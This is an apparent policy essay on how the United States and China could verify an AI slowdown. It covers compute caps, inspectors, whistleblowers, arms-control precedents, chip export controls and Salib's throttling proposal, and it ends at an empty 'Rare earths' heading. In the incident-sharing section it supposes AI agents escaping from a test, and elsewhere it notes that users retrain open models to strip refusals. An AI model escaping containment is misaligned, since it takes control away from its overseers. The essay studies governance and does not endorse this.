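Much of the work on this problem builds on *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. Under his proposal, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep enough records to prove how it had trained that model. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could gather a large number of untracked chips.

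Inspectors could test such records by repeating only a small fraction of the training run. Training changes a model gradually, and developers save copies along the way. Inspectors would pick two consecutive copies at random, rerun the training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and check that the result roughly matches the later one. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake records that pass this test, so inspectors would need further tests for forgeries.

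Repeating part of a run shows that the declared work is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. To rule out other work, inspectors have to account for all of a data centre's computing. They could attach power meters to the machines or record some of the data that passes between them, then check whether the declared work explains all the activity they detect.

Such measurements are imprecise, which matters more when the limit is low. Suppose each H100 performs 4×10^14 useful operations (FLOP) a second. A data centre with 10,000 of them can perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month. If the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 10%, a secret run of 10^24 FLOP could be hidden within that error, but not a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times the data centre's monthly capacity.

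Chips could also produce the evidence themselves by signing a record of the code they ran and the data they processed. This would be the most precise method, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips could withstand a determined government. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features in products from leading companies. If existing chips were too insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

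Separate devices avoid some of these difficulties, because both countries could inspect a simple design, and technicians could add the devices to existing data centres. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months of concentrated work, whereas new features inside chips would take several years to spread. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that goes into and out of a cluster, without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor. The method covers only chips inspectors already know about.

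Both governments would also want to protect their companies' secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two countries build and guard a neutral data centre together, though nobody has built one yet. A Chinese company would first give the inspectors a "cryptographic commitment", a short code calculated from its data. The code reveals nothing about the data but would no longer match if anyone changed the data. The company would later bring the data to the neutral site, where computers would confirm that it matched the code, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

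### Evaluators inside companies

A quicker option is Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside the companies. They would check both the finished models and how the company trains them, and would report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks, and names METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, as an example. Such evaluators would tell the American public more about Anthropic, but Beijing would have little reason to rely on an American evaluator at an American company.

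AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records for their own use, so inspectors could start with the largest jobs and ask staff what each one was for.

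The article calls this approach "whole-lab inspection" and argues that it needs no new technology. This seems right for companies that admit inspectors. Inspection would also cover rules that can't be checked by counting chips, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research without supervision. It would not reveal a military laboratory that the inspectors didn't know about. To find such laboratories, the article relies on chip records, satellite images and electricity use, which have the gaps described above.

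### Whistleblowers and intelligence

A secret AI project would need many people, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's first Gemini models. These totals probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as the workers who build and maintain data centres.

A whistleblower programme would let employees see some of what their employer had declared, so that they could recognise a lie. Inspectors would meet them regularly in private and might offer money or anonymity. They could also interview staff who had not come forward and compare their accounts. Interviews may be especially useful for checking a ban on certain kinds of research, because that research may need far fewer chips than a full training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026)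 notes that few people currently have the expertise to advance the frontier, so inspectors would have fairly few people to follow.

These programmes need little new technology, but they depend on employees who are willing to risk reporting a breach. A Chinese or American engineer who told a foreigner about a secret military project could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. Both countries would have to make it legal to report breaches to the inspectors, and employees would have to believe that they wouldn't be punished for it.

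The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a large project can be kept secret. It employed tens of thousands of people and ran for well over a decade before Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. A hidden AI project could be much smaller, especially if AI systems do more of the research.

Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission, using informants, intercepted messages and hacked computers. Baker and colleagues say that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government may hesitate to reveal evidence that could expose its source, and other countries may not believe a claim they can't check, as with the alleged Chinese nuclear test of 2020. Intelligence would therefore be most useful if it led to an inspection that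 everyone could see.

### How much a hidden cluster could do

The size of the smallest site inspectors need to find depends on the agreement's cap on training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight published proposals, four of which set a cap, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

The strictest cap comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to prevent superintelligence until it can be built safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Many existing models exceed the training cap, including the Chinese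 model DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers estimate took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train.

The time a secret training run takes is its total computation divided by the combined useful speed of the chips. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful FLOP a second, 100,000 chips perform 4×10^19 FLOP a second and finish a run of 5×10^26 FLOP in about 145 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site draws 140 MW. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

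| Hidden chips | Power | Run of 5×10^26 FLOP | Run of 10^25 FLOP | Run of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 145 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 4 years | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 40 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| 16 | 22 kW | 2,500 years | 50 years | 5 years |

A high compute cap is much easier to police than a low one because exceeding it takes a larger facility. To exceed a cap of 5×10^26 FLOP within a year, a cheat would need about 40,000 chips and 56 MW, well above the minimum size that satellites can reliably detect. But a cheat could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month with 1,000 chips, which might sit in an ordinary commercial building.

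This explains why MIRI's researchers also limit unmonitored groups to 16 chips. A group of that size would need five years to reach the banned level, though it could pass 10^22 FLOP, the level that requires approval, in about 18 days. But someone has to find the groups of 1,000 chips, and satellites probably can't detect them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier work on verification therefore begins with locating the chips. MIRI's strict cap would depend on a nearly complete chip count, and perhaps a million chips are currently unaccounted for.

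A higher cap would allow more dangerous models, and each year developers learn to do more with the same amount of computing. The easiest cap to verify may therefore be too high to prevent the harm people fear.

The million missing chips would be hard for a government to use secretly. Together they could finish a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP in about two weeks, but they would need 1.4 GW of power, more than a large nuclear reactor usually produces. They also have many owners, so a government would have to gather tens of thousands of them, or connect many smaller sites, without anyone noticing. Harack and colleagues cautiously assume that developers will be able to train a model across many sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to check smaller sites even under a high cap.

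### How repeated checks add up

No single check has to be very reliable, because inspectors can try again. Suppose they have a 30% chance of finding a hidden site each quarter. The chance that the site escapes four checks in a row is 0.7^4, or 24%, so inspectors have a 76% chance of finding it within a year. That would deter the potential cheat in the earlier example, who complies if the chance of being caught is above 60%.

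A cheater who finishes quickly faces fewer checks. A 145-day run would be checked once or twice, and inspectors would have a 30% chance of catching it with one check or 51% with two. But the cheater also has to buy the chips, construct the building and connect the power, which would probably take longer than the run. If inspectors can also spot the site during those months, they are much more likely to catch the cheater early.

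The 76% also depends on the checks being independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. If a data centre looks like a warehouse in the first satellite image, it will probably look like one in the fourth. In the worst case, the chance of detection after four checks is still 30%, the same as after one.

Inspectors can make their checks more independent of each other by using different methods. A false roof might hide a site from satellites, but an electrician could still report it, and a supplier's accounts could still show missing chips. Three independent methods that each have a 30% chance of detecting a violation in a given quarter would together have a 66% chance. Different methods can still fail together if the same security service is working to defeat all of them.

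### Could verification start now?

The studies seem to contradict each other on whether verification is possible yet. Harack and colleagues say that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to offer some assurance fairly soon, but think a government could probably defeat technical verification devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. AI Frontiers also says that only political will is missing.

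Much of this disagreement is about secrecy. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the task hard by assuming that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that inspectors may have to check even this work without learning its secrets. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, at least at first, and AI Frontiers would let inspectors read a company's internal messages. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a machine was doing, the owner could switch it off and let them confirm that it stayed off.

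Governments could therefore start checking declared data centres soon if they were willing to reveal many of their secrets. Otherwise, they would have to wait for better devices. A government that expected to lose control of AI within a year might accept inspectors in its laboratories, but one that saw a slowdown as a precaution probably would not.

The optimists have a weaker case on hidden sites. Human inspectors are ready now, but they can't visit sites they don't know about, and the existing count of chips is too incomplete to rule out a hidden cluster of tens of thousands of chips. That uncertainty may be tolerable under a high cap, at least for a while, but not under MIRI's lower one.

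Governments and donors have spent very little on closing these gaps. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. The largest grants they mention were $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider range. The total is roughly the price of a few hundred H100 chips. American and Chinese scientists could test such devices together without either government accepting any limit on AI, much as the two countries' nuclear laboratories did with monitoring equipment in the 1990s.

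## What verification can and cannot cover

How soon inspectors could start work depends largely on how much secrecy each government would give up. Older kinds of arms control had the same problem, which may explain why countries so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals that both stopped building weapons could keep the same balance of power for less money. Governments seldom make this bargain, and Coe and Vaynman (2020) conclude in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring is the main obstacle. A state will limit its weapons only if it can see that its rival is complying, but whatever the rival reveals to prove this may also show how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs a level of openness that reassures one side without endangering the other, and often no such level exists. Their main model lets only one state arm, but an appendix shows that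 the main results still hold when both can.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure that Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons that year but kept obstructing the inspectors, partly because it feared they would help the United States find its leaders and defences. The fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to listen to Iraqi military communications. By then the inspectors had left, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. The United States invaded in 2003, still convinced that Iraq had banned weapons, and found no stockpiles.

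An example with invented numbers shows how an agreement can fail in this way. Suppose that deterring a breach requires inspectors to have a better than 60% chance of catching it in time, and that the agreement is worth 15 points to the inspected country.

| Access for inspectors | Chance of catching a breach | Security cost to the inspected country |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 0 |
| Chip counts at declared sites | 45% | 5 |
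| Chip counts and yes-or-no devices | 65% | 10 |
| All code and internal messages | 85% | 30 |

Only the devices make an agreement possible. Chip counts alone are tolerable but don't deter cheating, and full access, though it does deter cheating, has drawbacks that outweigh the agreement's benefits. However, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that new sensors can make arms control harder if they also improve espionage.

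### What inspectors could learn in a data centre

The trade-off is probably worse for AI than for missiles. A missile base has one purpose, but a large data centre may run office software, medical research and military planning on the same machines. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The US government would therefore be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors watch a company train its next model.

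AI secrets are also easy to carry away. An American inspector at the Votkinsk missile plant couldn't leave with a missile, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized drive. A method that halves the cost of training may fit in a few sentences. As long as American companies are ahead, they have more of these secrets to lose, and a leak would speed up Chinese AI, which the agreement was meant to slow down. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of leaks and the loss of the American lead as drawbacks of their proposed treaty.

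China has reason to worry that inspections could help an enemy choose which data centres to attack. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that monitoring is harder to combine with security when forces are small. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it would lose a larger share of them if an enemy destroyed one site. American satellites can already find the largest Chinese data centres, but an inspector might learn which ones are used for military work.

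Limited access is a problem even for American evaluators at American companies. Thezvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but, to protect their intellectual property, the companies have not given them the full "employee-like access" they promised. The New Indian Express adds that under Amodei's plan each company would invite the evaluators and keep a "narrow" power to redact, whereas bank examiners work for the supervisor.

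War on the Rocks raises a deeper objection. Some Cold War agreements rested on rough equality, with each side accepting that the other could destroy it. If winning the AI race brought a lasting monopoly, the two sides might have no comparable reason to hold back. This objection is strong if governments expect such a monopoly, but weaker if they expect to lose control of the AI that would bring it. A serious accident could change their expectations. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes a scenario for a verified slowdown after such a "warning shot".

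### Checks that answer only yes or no

Inspectors may not need to see most of these secrets. Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on ways to prove that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design. One method is an "information barrier", a sealed device that measures the object and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, but the two countries never used them to verify disarmament.

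In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that doesn't record the warhead's secret design. The warhead's owner first loads detectors with the negative of the image that neutrons would make after passing through a real warhead. Inspectors then send neutrons through the object. A real warhead fills in the negative and leaves a uniform blank, while a fake leaves visible marks. The inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on which object, so the owner cannot prepare a special set for a fake.

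The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would do something similar for AI. But several yes-or-no answers can together reveal more than any one of them. If each answer about the size of a training run halves the possible range, ten answers narrow it by a factor of 1,024. The agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance.

Both sides would also have to trust the verification device. The host would fear that it leaked secrets, and the inspectors would fear that it reported compliance no matter what. They could build many copies and let each side take apart a random sample before using the rest. Even a perfect device would only check the computers connected to it, and only against rules precise enough for a machine to test.

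### Amodei's levels of agreement

According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's September essay describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The level just below a pause is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The essay also suggests sharing data on AI incidents with Beijing, which would be far less demanding than a speed limit.

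#### A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons

Amodei thinks the two countries could probably agree on this. He told CBS News, "Even the Chinese don't want that" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). A ban would have to cover both commercial models that might help terrorists and the governments' own laboratories.

Inspectors could test commercial models by asking them for forbidden help. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic trains its model Claude never to assist with such weapons and, since mid-2025, has also used classifiers. These separate programs detect and block dangerous answers, and in some models they account for almost 5% of running costs. They also annoy legitimate users. In a CBS interview summarised by 龙 in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, an article on a Chinese financial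 news site, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei said that biology students complain they can't use the model. A company under commercial pressure would therefore have reasons to weaken its safeguards.

These tests work less well for models whose weights anyone can download. A user can retrain such a model to remove its refusals and run it without the classifiers. Before the developer published the model, inspectors would have to find out what it could do.

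Nobody could reliably tell whether a military laboratory was using a private model to design a pathogen. The work might need few chips, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. But neither government has much to gain from such a weapon, since an epidemic could spread to its own population. When the gain from cheating (*G* in the earlier inequality) is small, even a small chance of detection can be enough to deter it. The ban might therefore hold without good verification, but its success would be weak evidence that an agreement that required governments to give up more would also hold.

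#### Sharing information on incidents

To check an exchange of incident data, each side would have to know what the other had left out. It could find out only about incidents that reached someone else's computers, because the victims could report them. An accident confined to a Chinese or American laboratory would probably stay secret unless an employee disclosed it.

Incident reports also involve the trade-off between transparency and security, because a government that reports how its AI agents escaped from a test reveals what those agents can do. But if a government left something out of its reports, the damage would be limited, because neither side would have slowed its development in return for the other's reports.

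#### A speed limit on self-improvement

Before the September summit, Amodei said that a speed limit on AI progress would be "very difficult" because of the military incentives to keep going, in remarks quoted by A Plebe's Site. His model for such a limit is SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count the missiles SALT limited, whereas a speed limit on AI needs "a speedometer nobody has built".

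Satellites couldn't count every missile because some were in storage, so the first SALT agreement, signed in 1972, limited launchers, meaning the silos on land and the tubes on submarines. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them. But the agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, which negotiators had no way to count, and both countries' long-range warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

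The second SALT agreement, signed in 1979, partly solved this with a counting rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. The agreement never entered into force, but both countries largely kept to it until 1986. An AI agreement could use a similar rule and count every data centre able to train a frontier model as training one, unless inspectors established otherwise.

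A counting rule would still limit the means of self-improvement but not its speed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", so a company could avoid that description by having an employee approve each step without understanding it.

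In his November essay, Amodei proposes speed limits as a principle for American legislation, to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". He wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would be easier to check than a rate. Inspectors would need to know when a company finished a model and when that model began working on the next one. They could find both dates in the company's computing and code records, but not in satellite images. The company might still cheat by calling a model unfinished while using it, or by splitting a large improvement into small updates that don't count as new models.

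In the CBS interview, Amodei suggested another way to set the limit, based partly on how fast evaluators say they can keep up. That might work within one country, but between rivals it would give the inspectors a reason to work slowly. The agreement would need deadlines for their reviews and a way to settle disputes.

#### A full pause

At a known site, a pause would be easier to check than a speed limit, because any new frontier training run would be a breach. But companies would keep using their existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. In Scher and colleagues' proposal, chip monitoring would start with this task.

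In conventional training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to one model. When people use a finished model, its copies run separately on small groups of chips, with much less traffic between groups. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many problems, then trains it on the successful attempts. The first step looks much like ordinary use, so inspectors might have to track what happens to the model's answers as well as monitor network traffic.

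A pause would increase the reward for cheating, because a secret project could advance while its rivals were paused. Thezvi interprets Amodei as objecting to an American pause that China doesn't join, and wants him to say whether he would support one that covered everyone. Better verification would make a universal pause more feasible, but it wouldn't address Amodei's objection that people would lose the benefits of AI.

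### Banning what could be seen

When negotiators can't verify the rule they want, they can choose a narrower one. On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. Seismic stations could detect large underground explosions, but small ones were hard to tell from earthquakes.

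The three countries had tried to ban underground tests as well. The Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year, but the Soviets offered no more than three, partly because they saw inspectors as spies. The narrower treaty avoided the dispute because countries could detect most other tests from a distance.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the arms race. Most American tests took place after that year, nearly all of them underground. China refused to sign, tested its first bomb in October 1964, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

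Better instruments later allowed stricter limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below the equivalent of 150,000 tonnes of TNT, but they argued for years over how to measure the yields. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty entered into force two years later. An AI agreement could also start with large data centres and add stricter rules as monitoring improved. But AI developers could get around such a limit faster than the nuclear powers improved their bombs.

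### Why compute limits weaken

A cap on compute becomes less effective every year because developers find algorithms that do more with the same number of operations. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely.

Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Their range was five to 14 months, which means efficiency grows between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that it grows about fourfold a year.

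Algorithmic progress may be slower at small scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold in small models between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. They concluded that some of the most important improvements help mainly in large training runs. If so, a strict cap would also slow algorithmic progress, since nobody could legally use those improvements at full scale.

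Even modest gains matter for verification. A cheat currently needs about 40,000 H100s to exceed a cap of 5×10^26 FLOP within a year, and satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000. A fourfold gain would let 10,000 chips do what 40,000 can do now, and the table shows how long that would take.

| Annual gain from algorithms | Value of the same compute after three years | Time until 10,000 chips do the work of 40,000 |
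|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.4 times as much | 41 months |
| 3-fold | 27 times as much | 15 months |
| 5-fold | 125 times as much | 10 months |

These estimates all predate the acceleration that Amodei says began in the summer of 2026, so they may understate the current rate of progress. If AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, progress could also speed up while a compute cap is in force.

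Developers can also improve a model after training it, for example by letting it use software tools, giving it more time to think, or training it further on a narrow task. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, found that most of the methods it studied improved a model as much as using more than five times the original training compute would have. The extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original run. A limit on training runs would miss most of these gains.

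With distributed training, a large run need not take place in one large building. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step, so they need very fast connections. Under a method called DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. In DeepMind's tests, this cut communication between sites about 500-fold. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread across three continents. By a standard formula, the run took about 6×10^22 FLOP, which is above the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval but far below the compute used in a frontier run.

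Released models create a further gap, because a developer can start from someone else's work. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B both took more compute to train than Scher and colleagues' proposed cap would allow, but anyone can download either model and train it further without coming near that cap. Negotiators could count the original compute towards the total, but that would ban almost any further training of these models, even for harmless purposes. Distillation from older models creates a similar problem, because inspectors might not know where the training data came from.

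Governments could lower the cap every year to offset better algorithms, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller sites. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on more efficient algorithms. The cap could then fall more slowly, but inspectors would have to rely more on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the research restrictions. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposed regulations would eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds, because dangerous models will probably need less compute. Capability tests measure danger better, but inspectors can test only the models they know about.

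### Catching large breaches in time

Supporters of a slowdown reply that inspectors need to find only breaches large enough to bring a decisive advantage, as long as they find them before breakout. Continuations argues for an agreement that is "coarse but verifiable" in this way.

The Iran nuclear deal followed this logic. Its negotiators aimed to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two to three months to at least a year. Iran put about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges into storage, where inspectors could watch them. The deal gave other countries more time to respond if Iran cheated, though it didn't make cheating impossible.

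Suppose that responding to a breach of an AI agreement takes three months, and that inspectors again have a 30% chance of finding a secret project each quarter. If breakout takes a year, they can make three checks in time to respond, for a 66% chance of finding the project, which exceeds the 60% needed in the earlier example. If breakout takes six months, they can make only one, and the chance falls to 30%.

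A small secret project may also bring little advantage over a rival with many more chips. If a cheat trained a model on 10,000 hidden chips for a year, a country with a million similar chips could do the same computing in less than four days. That country could therefore tolerate some uncertainty about small sites, as long as it kept its own chips and staff ready. But it could catch up only by ending its own slowdown. It might also lack the algorithms the cheat had discovered, or face an attack before it could respond.

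Either country could also openly break the agreement by expelling inspectors and using its declared data centres for prohibited training. The other side would know at once, but a million chips could finish a very large training run within weeks. An agreement could lengthen that time by requiring countries to store some chips, or the switches that connect them, under seal elsewhere. This would be expensive, and companies using that equipment to serve customers would object.

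Amodei warns of this kind of breakout, in which democracies cut back because they believe China has too, and China then stops complying. By that time, he says, AI may be powerful enough to give China geopolitical dominance. The danger grows if an AI system can quickly build a better one, because each month before detection then helps the cheating country more. Nobody knows how long breakout would take under those conditions, so negotiators can't yet calculate how often inspectors would have to visit.

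Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by only the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before another country caught up. A coarse agreement could therefore begin with those two countries, but it would need inspectors in others to hold for longer.

Whether catching only large breaches is enough also depends on which danger a government fears. A government that mainly fears its rival gaining a decisive lead can ignore a hidden project too small to produce one. But if it fears that a single developer could lose control of a dangerous system, having more chips than the violator offers little protection, and even a small hidden project matters once algorithms are good enough for it to build such a system.

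## What could follow a breach

Premise 5 is that the other parties could not respond effectively to a breach, even if they detected it in time. A response deters cheating only if a government has prepared it, would be willing to carry it out, and could do so quickly enough for it to take effect within the breakout time.

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 shows why preparing for a breach matters. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing without a treaty or inspectors. At the end of August 1961 Moscow announced that it would resume, and by early November it had carried out more than 50 tests. The United States managed a small underground test within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. The Soviet resumption was not a clear breach, since President Eisenhower had said that the United States no longer felt bound. Still, when the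 Senate considered the Partial Test Ban Treaty two years later, American military chiefs insisted on keeping the means to resume atmospheric tests quickly.

Willingness can be added to the earlier inequality. Let *q* be the chance that the other side carries out its response after catching a breach early, and assume that an unanswered breach pays as well as an undetected one. Deterrence then requires

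*p* × *q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a cheat stands to gain 60 points and lose 40, and inspectors have a 70% chance of catching it early, the chance of a response must be above 86% to deter it. If the cheat stands to lose 90, the chance need only be above 57%. But heavier penalties usually do more harm to those who impose them, so raising the loss (*L*) tends to lower the chance of a response (*q*).

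### Resuming development

The mildest response to a breach is for a government to end its own slowdown. It can do this without anyone's permission and has an obvious interest in doing so, so a country that cheats should expect it. But this brings back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, so a government that fears losing control of AI more than it fears its rival might hesitate.

This response works better for the United States than for China. During a slowdown, Chinese developers would have few new American models to learn from, and ChinaTalk estimates that without such help their lag behind American developers would be about twice as long. A secret Chinese project might therefore take longer to catch up than the usual estimates of the lag suggest, giving Washington more time to respond.

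China has much less computing power to switch back on than the United States. In *The Lithography Lever*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, co-host Aqib Zakaria put China's own chips at around a million H100-equivalents in October 2026, with almost another million rented abroad, compared with more than 30 million for the United States. He called all such numbers hazy, but even a large error would leave China far behind.

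### Withholding chips

The United States could also stop supplying chips to China, though it has changed its policy on selling them several times. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the Trump administration let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume some sales to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue. By December it had approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200. *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, from the personal newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that by May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had shipped none. Beijing told Chinese companies to pause their orders and use domestic chips.

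The United States tightened the controls again with a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) announced on 15 November. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it rents more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. That threshold equals about 760 H100s by Nvidia's published figures. Data centres abroad also need permission to start renting out that much on chips they already have.

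The rule restricts exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as well, because American officials think buyers there may pass them on to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule narrows the ways factories can show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

These changes could matter a great deal, because ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips abroad supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. It also points out that Chinese companies could switch from renting in Malaysia to renting from data centres in Virginia, because the rule doesn't apply inside the United States. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that providing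 computing power was outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that Congress will add more controls to the annual defence bill in December.

Stopping chip sales would be a slow response to a breach, because China would keep the chips it already had. Suppose China has 2 million H100-equivalents and adds a million a year, half of them from abroad. If Washington stopped the foreign supply six months before breakout, China would have 2.25 million chips at breakout instead of 2.5 million, only 10% fewer. Cutting off the chips China rents would work much faster, removing 40% of its AI compute at once by ChinaTalk's estimate.

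But if the November rule succeeds, China will lose access to most of the chips it rents abroad before any agreement exists, so Washington won't be able to threaten to cut it off later.

### Salib's proposal

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would use the threat earlier, to obtain an agreement. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and his co-author, the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argue that China will refuse any deal to slow AI that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI, and to drop the threat and slow down too if China accepts a slowdown.

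Their claim about second place is plausible. A freeze at present levels would leave the United States with at least ten times as much compute as China. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that it would also stop China just as its faster-growing electricity supply was becoming an advantage. Some Chinese experts also seem to doubt that such agreements end well for the weaker side. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a conversation in Beijing in which its author mentioned how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to start working together on nuclear risks after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. A Chinese counterpart replied that things had turned out badly for the Soviets.

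Invented numbers show how the threat might change China's choice.

| Outcome | Value to China |
|---|---|
| Racing with today's access to chips | 40 |
| A mutual slowdown that lets China catch up over time | 35 |
| Racing while throttled | 20 |
| A slowdown that freezes the American lead | 15 |

Without a threat, China prefers racing (worth 40) to either a mutual slowdown (worth 35) or a freeze. If it is certain to be throttled for refusing a deal, racing is worth only 20, so it accepts the slowdown but still rejects the freeze. It also accepts the slowdown if it thinks the chance of being throttled, *t*, is above 25%, because refusing is then worth 40 − 20*t*, which is less than 35.

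China must also believe the throttling would stop if it signed. If it expects Congress to keep tightening the controls anyway, it has little reason to give anything up. The offer would probably also have to include some way for China to narrow the gap, since a mutual slowdown at present levels would keep it in the second place it refuses to accept. Goldstein and Salib had already argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that collaboration was the rational American response to China's progress, so for them throttling seems to be a way to get cooperation.

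#### Rare earths

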